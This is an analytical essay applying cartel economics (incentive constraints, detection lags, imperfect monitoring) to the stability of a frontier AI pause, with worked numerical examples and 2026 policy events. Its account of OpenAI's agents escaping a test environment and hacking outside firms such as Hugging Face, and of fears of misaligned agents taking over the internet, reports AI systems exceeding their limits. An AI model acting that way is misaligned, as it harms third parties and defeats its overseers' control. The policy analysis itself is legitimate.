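# What the economics of cartel enforcement teaches about keeping a frontier AI moratorium stable

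## Why a pause on frontier AI resembles a cartel

A moratorium on frontier AI, or a pause, is an agreement or rule under which developers stop or limit developing more capable frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work to surpass them. A slowdown is a milder measure under which that work continues at a lower rate. No moratorium was in force in early December 2026, although the heads of several leading AI companies had by then endorsed a slowdown. Any moratorium would face a problem that economists have long studied in cartels, which is that each party does best if the others hold back while it carries on in secret.

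### Why cartel members cheat

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to restrict output or raise prices. The agreement is fragile because the members do not merge. Each keeps its own customers and profits and still decides how much to ship.

Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same chemical at a cost of $10 a unit, and the price in dollars is 130 minus the total number of units they sell. If they compete, each sells 40 units, the price is $50, and each earns 40 × (50 − 10) = $1,600. If they agree to sell only 30 each, the price rises to $70 and each earns 30 × (70 − 10) = $1,800. If A then secretly goes back to selling 40, the price falls to $60, A earns $2,000, and B, which kept to the agreement, earns $1,500.

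| | B sells 30 | B sells 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells 30** | A $1,800, B $1,800 | A $1,500, B $2,000 |
| **A sells 40** | A $2,000, B $1,500 | A $1,600, B $1,600 |

A and B each earn more by selling 40, whatever the other does. If they compete only once, both cheat and both end up with $1,600. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Real firms compete month after month, so the fear of retaliation may keep A honest, but B has to notice the cheating first. B cannot see A's shipments, only a lower price, which weak demand would also cause. Defection, or secret cheating, means breaking an agreement while appearing to keep it.

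B cannot sue A either, because antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain competition. The core US provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, makes price fixing a crime, and in the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes such agreements void. A firm that went to court over a broken quota would be confessing to an illegal agreement. Germany was one exception. Its Imperial Court upheld a cartel contract in 1897, and German cartels could sue their own members for decades afterwards. Nearly everywhere else, cartels have had to police themselves.

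### What a moratorium would restrict

Proposals to limit AI differ in what they would restrict. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The letter had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. The older *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop together when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that labs should pause in that event.

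Other versions control the timing of development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, proposes that developers space out new generations of models by calendar date, which outsiders can easily observe, and that everyone be allowed to speed up again if one side defects.

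All of these have the structure of the chemical firms' agreement. The parties hold back together because restraint adds little safety if a rival near the frontier carries on. Each has a private incentive to continue, and much of the relevant work happens inside data centres, where the others cannot see it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described nearly the same problem in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." Axios used the textbook name for this problem in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

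Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, pointed out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all call AI a huge danger, and asked what stops them from settling it among themselves. This seems a fair point about reaching a bargain, which cartel members often do without much trouble. Their troubles tend to start afterwards, when each member wonders what the others are doing.

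### From essay to partial slowdown in 2026

In June, Anthropic said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also need to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw much less value in stopping alone, which would mostly change who the front-runner was.

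On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A week later, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The statement asked for the means to slow development but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

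The language became bolder in September. On the 4th, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (New York State Assembly, 2026). On the 12th, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk agreed within hours, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted all four of the biggest labs as endorsing a slower pace by the end of the day. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

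For the international step, Amodei ranked the agreements that the United States and its adversaries might sign. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives the order, from most to least feasible:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body.
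3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models develop improved versions of themselves.

Amodei does not want to go as far as a full pause. In a second essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. A week later he sounded a little more open to a pause. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last.

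Amodei argues for the speed limit on the grounds that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and that doing so could improve safety a great deal. Cartel arithmetic gives this some support. If the two chemical firms agree on 35 units each instead of 30, each earns $1,750 and keeps three quarters of the gain over open competition. The reward for secretly going back to 40 units falls from $200 to $50. The exact fractions are specific to this example, but members commonly have less to gain from cheating on a mild limit than on a severe one.

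Mild restraint may not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that an international deal is probably unavoidable and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate from there. The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If it takes a decade of slowdown rather than a year or two, the parties will need an agreement that many would like to break, instead of a milder one that few would bother to break.

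What had anyone actually done by early December? There was some action, nearly all of it voluntary or by one company at a time:

- OpenAI announced in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, recalled.
- In late September, at the United Nations, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, an account for the Future of Life Institute.
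- The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators.
- Anthropic put off pretraining its next Claude model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. As Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported, the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

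None of this is a moratorium, and no rival has committed to matching Anthropic's delay. Lifland estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. If the company kept up the 14-day wait, the median delay to the full automation of AI research would be about two weeks. These estimates come from one group's forecasting model and have wide uncertainty, but the mechanism is familiar. A limit on one activity shifts competition to activities that remain unrestricted, as when US regulators fixed air fares before 1978 and airlines competed on meals and the number of flights.

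### Two uses of cartel economics

The economics of cartels bears on a pause in two ways, and they run in opposite directions.

In one version of the analogy, the moratorium is the cartel, and its supporters want it to survive. Some real cartels lasted for years even though their members had strong reasons to cheat. They divided the market, checked one another's sales and responded to cheating, and how they did so is evidence about what might keep a pause stable.

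In the other, the cartel is whoever breaks the pause. A clandestine project, meaning a hidden AI development effort that violates a moratorium, would need engineers and executives, and probably a chip supplier and a data centre operator, all of whom would have to keep quiet. That makes it a conspiracy, and antitrust authorities have decades of practice in turning conspirators against one another. Their main tool is leniency, or amnesty, which gives full or partial immunity from penalties to a participant who reports the conspiracy, usually the first to do so. A related tool is the whistleblower reward, paid to an individual whose information leads to a successful enforcement action.

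| In a cartel | Under a frontier AI moratorium |
|---|---|
| Member | A developer, or a government that answers for its developers |
| Output limit | A cap on training runs or on computing power for AI research, or a minimum gap between model generations |
| Secret price cut | A concealed training run, or covert use of a new model to build its successor |
| Price war | The other parties go back to full-speed development |
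| Antitrust authority | A regulator or international inspectorate that looks for violations |
| Leniency applicant | A firm or person inside a clandestine project who reports it first, in return for immunity |

An antitrust authority tries to break up cartels, whereas an AI regulator would defend the agreement among developers and try to break up the secret agreement inside any firm that violated it. Supporters of a pause therefore want trust to grow between the parties and to collapse within any hidden project, and a measure that helps with one of these aims could hinder the other.

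### Where the comparison strains

The most obvious difference between a cartel and a pause is who gets hurt. In the example above, buyers pay $70 for something that would cost them $50 under competition, so everyone but the members should be glad when the cartel falls apart. A pause is meant to protect outsiders from AI systems that escape control or from people who misuse them. It would also hurt outsiders in some ways. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and patients would wait longer for any cures a pause delayed. Still, if the danger is as supporters of a pause describe, the collapse of the agreement is the bad outcome, and some lessons of antitrust enforcement have to be reversed.

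Within one country, a legislature could also make a pause law by forbidding certain training runs and punishing violators, and the parties would then not have to rely on retaliation. Law helps much less between countries. No court has authority over both the United States and China, so a pause between them most closely resembles a self-policing cartel. A voluntary agreement among American companies falls somewhere in between, since no statute backs it and it might even violate antitrust law.

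Cheating could also bring a much larger gain in a pause than in a cartel. Firm A gains $200 by cheating, and B can still punish it the next month. A developer that secretly broke a pause might win a decisive lead, an advantage in AI so large that the others could no longer catch up or retaliate. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter a developer that expected such a lead.

Some critics think a slowdown resembles a cartel more closely than its supporters would like. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race to the bottom is a real danger but asks whether the industry should police itself. He observes that the company calling for restraint is winning the race and preparing to go public. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote, in a post that Berkowitz quoted, that Amodei's plan would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with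 Anthropic."

Critics can point to Amodei's promise, in the first essay, of time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which must read differently to a company or country that is behind. Cartels that set quotas by past market share freeze the ranking in the same way. However, Altman runs Anthropic's chief rival and still endorsed the plan, which is odd if its effect is simply to hand Anthropic the market. (Musk's endorsement is weaker evidence, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centre capacity.) But a runner-up may prefer freezing the race to losing it, and both firms would gain if the rules kept newcomers out, so their agreement does little to answer Karpf.

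The motives of the people proposing a pause affect whether it would hold, even though they do not settle whether it would make anyone safer. A party that sees the terms as meant to keep it in second place has one more reason to cheat. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a partial remedy, slowing everyone's new generations of models while leaving the laggards room to catch up. Its precedent is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviets were slightly behind in delivery systems when the early talks began, but they still preferred a freeze that locked in a small American advantage to a race they might lose badly.

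## When secretly breaking the pause pays

A party considering secretly breaking a pause weighs a gain now against a loss later. Economists who study cartels express this tradeoff as an incentive constraint, an inequality that holds when a party gains more by complying than by defecting. The same inequality applies to a pause if it also accounts for two possibilities, that winning the AI race could put the winner beyond retaliation and that the AI could ruin the winner along with everyone else.

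### The incentive constraint

The standard version goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), which showed that rivals who meet repeatedly can keep an agreement without a court, provided they are patient enough and each expects a breach to bring back open competition permanently. Fudenberg and Maskin, who later generalised the result, call Friedman's work an early exception because most theorists of repeated games had ignored discounting, which means valuing a later payoff less than the same payoff today.

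Suppose each party earns c a month while everyone complies, d a month while it cheats unnoticed, and p a month once the others have noticed and gone back to competing, with d > c > p. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of $1 received a month from now. If δ is 0.95, $100 next month is worth $95 now. The detection lag L is the number of months between the start of the cheating and the others' response.

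Complying forever is worth c / (1 − δ) today. Cheating brings d for L months and p ever after, which is worth [d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L] / (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

c ≥ d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L,

which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

The payoffs and probabilities in this and later worked examples are illustrative. If c = 10, d = 16 and p = 4, the right-hand side is 6/12, or 0.5. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, δ^L stays above 0.5 for about 13 months, so the others have to catch a cheat within that time. With a factor of 0.90, they have only about six months.

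Few governments are so impatient that they would value a benefit next month at only 90% of the same benefit this month. But the discount factor also includes the chance that the agreement ends for an unrelated reason, such as an election. A party that expects a 5% chance each month of the pause ending anyway should discount the future benefits of complying by at least 5% a month.

The payoffs of the two chemical firms described earlier also give a bound of 0.5. A milder agreement can withstand slower detection. If the firms agree on 35 units each instead of 30, the bound drops to 0.25, and with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 they can tolerate a detection lag of 27 months.

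The constraint has to hold for every member separately. *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (2018) applies the one-period version to a cartel whose members sell goods of different quality, and finds that the constraint is tightest for the supplier with the lowest profit margin under open competition. A pause is therefore in trouble if one of its six members is badly tempted to break it, even if the average member is content.

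### How the constraint fares on real cartels

In *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, Igami and Sugaya (2021) tested the theory on the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, in which the Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other producers fixed the output of 16 products. They estimated demand and costs for the four products with good enough data (vitamins A, C and E, and beta carotene), largely from evidence in American litigation. They then calculated what each firm would have earned each month by complying, cheating or competing. They set the detection lag at three months, because cartel members checked one another's sales at quarterly meetings, and the discount factor at 0.8 a year, or about 0.98 a month.

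The vitamin C constraint probably failed in 1995, the year that cartel collapsed. The other three cartels' constraints held with slack until 1999, when prosecutors ended the cartels. This is a good result for such a simple theory, but the test isn't fully independent. Igami and Sugaya chose 0.8 partly because a lower value made the vitamin C cartel unstable almost from the start, while a higher one could make it stable throughout.

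They also varied the lag. Cutting it to one month would have helped the cartel only slightly, but extending it to twelve months would have made collusion unsustainable. These figures are specific to vitamins, but if a pause behaves similarly, its supporters should worry more about violations going unseen for a year than about cutting a few weeks from an already short delay.

By 1995, producers in China, who were outside the cartel, had expanded rapidly, with more than 20 firms entering the market, and demand growth had slowed. In simulations, neither development alone was enough to break the cartel. Roche had the least reason to cheat in 1991 but the most by 1995. It had the lowest costs but a fixed quota, so as outsiders took more of the market, it stood to win a larger share in open competition. If the members' costs had been equal, cheating would never have become worthwhile for any of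 them. By analogy, a country that stayed outside a pause and kept developing AI could weaken the pause for everyone inside, and the strongest member might be the first to leave.

The vitamin C members kept assuming that Chinese output would stop growing. Igami and Sugaya found that the cartel could not have started if its members had foreseen that growth. If everyone knows that someone will cheat in a certain future month, the agreement will end then anyway, so the threat of ending it doesn't deter anyone from cheating the month before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the present. A pause that all parties expect to fail in three years is therefore weak from its first day.

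### Why temptation peaks in a boom

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that cartel members are most tempted to cheat during a boom, because a cheat profits from unusually large sales now and is punished later, when sales are back to normal. To get through a boom, a cartel may have to lower its price so that cheating gains less. If a boom doubles the payoffs until the cheating is noticed, and they then return to normal, the bound in the example rises from one half to two thirds. At a discount factor of 0.95, the tolerable lag falls from 13 months to seven.

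The argument depends on the boom being temporary. If the market keeps growing, future profits from the cartel grow too, so members have more to lose by cheating. The vitamin C cartel ended as demand growth slowed, which fits this pattern better than it fits a price war during a boom.

AI progress seems closer to the boom. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If so, a month of hidden work is worth more than it was a year ago, and each hidden month can make the next more productive. The benefit of complying doesn't obviously grow as well, because parties that comply forgo that progress. If the defector's monthly gain grows by 10% for every month the defection goes unnoticed, the tolerable lag in the example falls from 13 months to nine.

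*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes a related problem. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) Governments can restrict access to computing power more easily than they can restrict research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, whatever computing power escapes the restrictions produces more capable AI. Carlsmith thinks this could significantly limit how long restraint lasts, especially between countries that do not trust each other. In the constraint, d rises slowly while c stays the same. If the parties could predict the month in which d overtakes c, they would break the pause before then. Probably nobody could predict it, and that may help the pause, as uncertainty about Chinese output helped the vitamin makers.

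### A lead that nobody can take back

So far the others can always retaliate. Let q be the chance that a defector gains a decisive lead before they catch it, and let w be the value of that lead per month. Complying now pays if

c ≥ d(1 − δ^L) + δ^L[(1 − q)p + qw].

If w is 100, a very patient party, for which δ^L is close to 1, compares 10 from complying with 4(1 − q) + 100q from cheating. It complies only if q is at most 6/96, or 6.25%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit falls to about 4% for a six-month lag and about 1% for a one-year lag. Enough patience always makes compliance the better choice under the ordinary constraint, but not here, because a patient party also puts a high value on a permanent prize.

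A project that stays hidden longer presumably has a better chance of gaining a decisive lead. If that chance is 1% for each hidden month, the tolerable lag at a discount factor of 0.95 falls from 13 months to four.

A prize of 100 may be too high. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 series of essays that the United States must win the race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions two of his assumptions: that China would not start a preventive war before the United States built it, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. A rival that expects to lose everything has little reason to wait, so a secret project is worth less if war is a likely response, even when the project is ahead.

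### What the defector believes about the danger

The winner might also lose control of what it builds. Suppose that, for the defector, a decisive lead is worth 100 if all goes well and a catastrophe is worth −200. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, the expected prize is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, the same as the party gets by complying. A patient party then has no reason to gamble on a lead. It may still be tempted to cheat to earn 16 instead of 10 for a few months, so the others still have to detect cheating reasonably fast.

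| Defector's estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Expected prize (w) | Highest q at which a very patient party complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 6.25% |
| 10% | 70 | 9.1% |
| 20% | 40 | 16.7% |
| 30% | 10 | any |

The first column holds beliefs about the risk, and the true risk affects a government's decision only through them. Two governments under the same treaty and the same inspections could behave quite differently because one of them thinks the danger is mostly hype. That government is the most likely to cheat, and it would probably also take the fewest precautions in its hidden project. Critics are right to stress this problem, which any pause would have.

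Beliefs can change fast after an accident. According to Axios, Altman called the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the first he had experienced "viscerally", and said that it forced the company to pause its own model training. The same incident made Amodei fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. A leader who believes this needs less monitoring during a pause, at least for a while.

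The estimated chance of catastrophe can also fall. A pause is supposed to give safety research time to succeed, and if success lowers the estimate from 30% to 10%, the expected prize in the table rises from 10 back to 70. The temptation to cheat would then be strongest shortly before the pause was due to end, when the parties might be inclined to relax the monitoring.

### Can a pause be in a state's own interest?

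Some critics hold that a pause is a dominated strategy, one that a self-interested party should reject whatever the others do. They argue that cooperation in a repeated game depends on the game continuing, and a decisive lead ends it. Hidden AI work can also pass for permitted research until it crosses the threshold, they say, so nobody can rule out that a rival is already cheating. When the odds are unknowable, they recommend minimax regret, the rule of choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the outcome a party got and the best it could have got. They conclude that this rule favors racing, because a party that paused and lost would miss an enormous prize, while one that raced needlessly would lose only a tolerable status quo.

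A decisive lead would end the game, but cooperation does not require a game that might last forever. A game with a 5% chance of ending each month is certain to end eventually, and an otherwise perfectly patient player would simply use a monthly discount factor of 0.95. A decisive lead is a harder problem because one player can choose to end the game and profit from doing so. The term q already accounts for this, and the result depends heavily on whether q is 1% or 20%.

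The step about regret depends on which disasters one counts. With the same payoffs, a party that paused when it could have won safely regrets 100 − 10 = 90. A party that raced and lost control when its rival would have complied regrets 10 + 200 = 210, so the rule favors pausing. But adding a case in which the rival cheats and loses control, while one's own project would have arrived first and been safe, raises the regret of pausing to 300, and the rule then favors racing. Because one added scenario can reverse its result, the rule cannot show that pausing is dominated. Racing would dominate only if it were at least as good in every case, and it is worse when it ends in catastrophe and the rival would have held back.

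*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, offers a more careful model. Two equal countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower one has a chance x of getting there first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss that represents catastrophe.

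Accelerating against a rival that holds back raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the expected damage that both countries share. If the gain exceeds the damage, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If the gain is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is stable but so is a mutual race. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so a country that expects damage above 16 has no reason to abandon a mutual slowdown.

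Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation can survive in the repeated version, even though AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, which is supposed to make cooperation impossible. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if the countries gain more in the meantime when both hold back than when both race. It therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. They also stress that cooperation fails unless each country can verify what the other is doing.

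*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that self-interest can favour a moratorium. In its model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI experts, while a win by a pausing state carries none. The crucial quantity is C, the harm a state expects from uncontrolled superintelligence, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

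Their formulas give the value of C above which a state prefers to pause:

| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, winner's advantage 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, winner takes all, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning an even contest | always pauses | 1.4 |
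| Laggard in the same contest | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For equal states in a winner-takes-all race, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable at any C between 1.6 and 8.9, and which one the states end up in depends on trust. In the earlier example, a loss of 200 against a prize of 100 gives a C of 2, which is enough to keep a mutual pause but far below the 8.9 needed for a state to pause alone. The last two rows matter for the United States and China because the state that is behind needs a much higher C before it will pause. With C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

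The model's assumptions favor a pause. Pausing removes the whole risk, and one of the two states still gets superintelligence in the end, so they give up almost nothing by pausing together. The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumed uncertainty, which nobody can measure. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The team's conclusions are restrained, though. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language account of the work, does not predict a pause, and it concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

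The two models differ on whether a state should race when its rival is already racing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing is then always the better choice, because the shared danger exists either way. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins, so a state might rationally pause alone to keep some chance of a safe victory. The first assumption seems more realistic when the rival is close to the finish, because a state's own caution does little to protect it from another state's runaway system. If so, a pause by one country can make sense as an opening offer but not as a lasting policy.

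In both models, a party that fears the danger enough does not want to break a mutual pause, so neither supports the claim that pausing is dominated. But neither includes a detection lag. Their players choose between open strategies, and nobody runs a secret project for nine months while pretending to comply. We can use the models to help judge whether there is an agreement worth enforcing, but we need the cartel constraint to work out how fast enforcement has to be.

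### How much advantage a speed limit gives up

Amodei argues for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement on the grounds that a country would lose little strategic advantage under it. This looks right as far as cheating is concerned. Suppose that development at full speed adds 10 units of capability a month. Under a complete halt, a hidden project gains 60 units on its honest rivals in six months. Under a limit of 5 units a month, it gains only 30, because its rivals keep advancing too. A defector is therefore less likely to gain a decisive lead under a speed limit than under a halt.

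The claim about the lead itself is weaker, because it depends on whom the limit binds. If the leader can manage 10 units a month and the follower 4, a limit of 5 slows only the leader, whose lead then grows by 1 unit a month instead of 6. The leader keeps its existing lead but gives up most of the growth in it, which is a substantial concession if, as Amodei believes, AI is starting to speed up its own development.

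The leader would lose more from a full halt than from a speed limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Under a fixed ceiling like this, the leader would have to stop at the ceiling, while a follower could keep improving until it caught up.

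It is less clear how large the American lead is to begin with. Anthropic has written that Chinese labs are "not far behind" on model intelligence and that a shortage of computing power limits their ability to keep up. If so, the lead would survive a slowdown only as long as the shortage did. In the same essay where he promises to preserve the lead, Amodei also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). According to EconoTimes, he more recently included chip export controls among the measures he prefers to a temporary halt.

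So the claim that a speed limit gives up little applies mostly to the United States, and it assumes that export controls keep working. China would be accepting a speed limit on top of an embargo, and Beijing's hostile reply suggests that it sees little benefit in the bargain. The controls could still stabilise an agreement, since a hidden Chinese project short of chips is less likely to win a decisive lead. But they also make compliance less attractive. If resentment of the controls reduced China's payoff from complying from 10 to 8 and left the other payoffs unchanged, a very patient China would comply only if its chance of a decisive lead was at most 4.2%, instead of 6.25%. The controls would therefore make the agreement more stable only if they cut that chance by more than a third.

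## Telling cheating from noise

The incentive constraint takes the detection lag as given. In practice the lag depends on what the honest members of an agreement can see, which is usually only noisy signs of what the others do. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, and they first studied it in sellers who had to work out whether a month of poor sales was due to bad luck or a rival's secret discount.

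### Stigler's information problem

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms in a concentrated industry want to collude, and argued that they often fail because they lack the information to police their agreement. A firm that secretly cuts its price will deny it, blame a disobedient subordinate or hide the discount in some other term of the sale. Customers' reports are unreliable because they sometimes invent offers from rival sellers to get a better deal. But a discount is only worth giving if it wins business, so the other sellers can infer it from the customers they lose.

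Cartel members would lose some customers even if nobody cheated. Carlton and Peltzman (2010) illustrate the difficulty in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* with six sellers and 60 buyers. Each buyer wants one unit a week and rolls a die to pick the seller. Each seller averages 10 sales a week, but by chance will make seven or fewer in about one week out of five. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical week strays from the average, is 2.89 sales.

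Now suppose that this seller loses one sale a week to a rival's discounts. After T weeks it has lost T sales, while luck alone typically moves the total by 2.89 × √T. If the seller waits for a shortfall twice that size before suspecting cheating, it will wait about 33 weeks. If it loses two sales a week, it will wait only a little over eight. A rival can therefore cheat unnoticed for much longer if it takes fewer sales each week.

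Cheating is easier to detect when there are more buyers. With 600 buyers instead of 60, the typical weekly swing shrinks from 29% of a seller's sales to 9%. Large buyers have the opposite effect, because more sales depend on each random choice. In Stigler's more elaborate test, a seller suspects a rival only if the seller loses unusually many of its regular customers and an unusual number of them go to that rival. The last column of this table, calculated from his figures, gives roughly how much a cheat could add to its sales by taking a little from every rival before any of them became suspicious.

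| Sellers | Regular buyers | Share of buyers who stay with their seller each round | Largest gain without suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 90% | 4% |
| 5 | 100 | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 49% |
| 10 | 400 | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 100 | 70% | 74% |
| 10, with the other nine pooling their records | 100 | 90% | 29% |

With ten sellers, a cheat takes too little from each of the others for them to notice. Pooling their records makes cheating much easier to detect, although one of the sellers in the pool may be the cheat. Detection is harder when buyers change often, so Stigler expected collusion to work badly in construction, where the important buyers are new nearly every time. He expected it to work best against governments, because they open sealed bids in public, which reveals any price cut at once.

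Stigler's own evidence was thin. As he predicted, the American steel products with the widest spread of prices in 1939 also had the largest average discounts, but he did not consider this strong support.

A frontier AI pause would have few members, which should make cheating easier to spot. In other respects it looks more like construction, because each member does a few large, irregular things, such as building a data centre or training a new model, and there aren't hundreds of small transactions to average over. Cheating also has no close equivalent of the lost customer, who exists because a secret discount is only worth giving if it takes business from somebody. A secret training run takes nothing visible from the parties that comply. They may feel the loss only when the defector uses the model, and by then the defector may have a decisive lead.

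### Price wars in which nobody cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what a cartel should do when its members see a bad signal and cannot tell what caused it. In their model, as with the two chemical firms, each member sees only the market price, and overproduction and weak demand both lower that price. The members agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed time before the cartel resumes.

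In the model, price wars happen even though no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that complying is in everyone's interest, so when the price drops, they all know that weak demand caused it. They still have to start a price war, because if they excused the drop, some firm would soon overproduce and blame weak demand.

A simpler two-firm version, familiar from Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook, gives exact numbers. Ellison (2022) derives them in *Dynamic Competition*, a set of MIT lecture slides. In each period, no customers turn up with probability α. Otherwise they all buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether there were no customers or its rival undercut it. Both firms charge the monopoly price until one of them sells nothing. Then both sell at cost for T periods, earning no profit,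 before returning to the monopoly price.

Let π be the monopoly profit for one period, δ the discount factor, and V the value today of being in the cooperative phase. If customers turn up, each firm earns π/2 and cooperation continues. If they don't, the firms earn nothing and the price war begins in the next period. So

V = (1 − α)(π/2 + δV) + αδ^(T+1)V.

A firm that slightly undercuts its rival earns the whole of π if customers turn up. The rival sells nothing either way, so a price war is certain to follow, and cheating is worth

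(1 − α)π + δ^(T+1)V.

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortest price war that deters cheating is:

| Chance of a bad signal by luck (α) | Shortest price war that works (T) | Share of time spent in price wars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 periods | 17% |
| 0.20 | 2 periods | 29% |
| 0.30 | 4 periods | 55% |
| 0.40 | 8 periods | 76% |
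| 0.45 | none | – |

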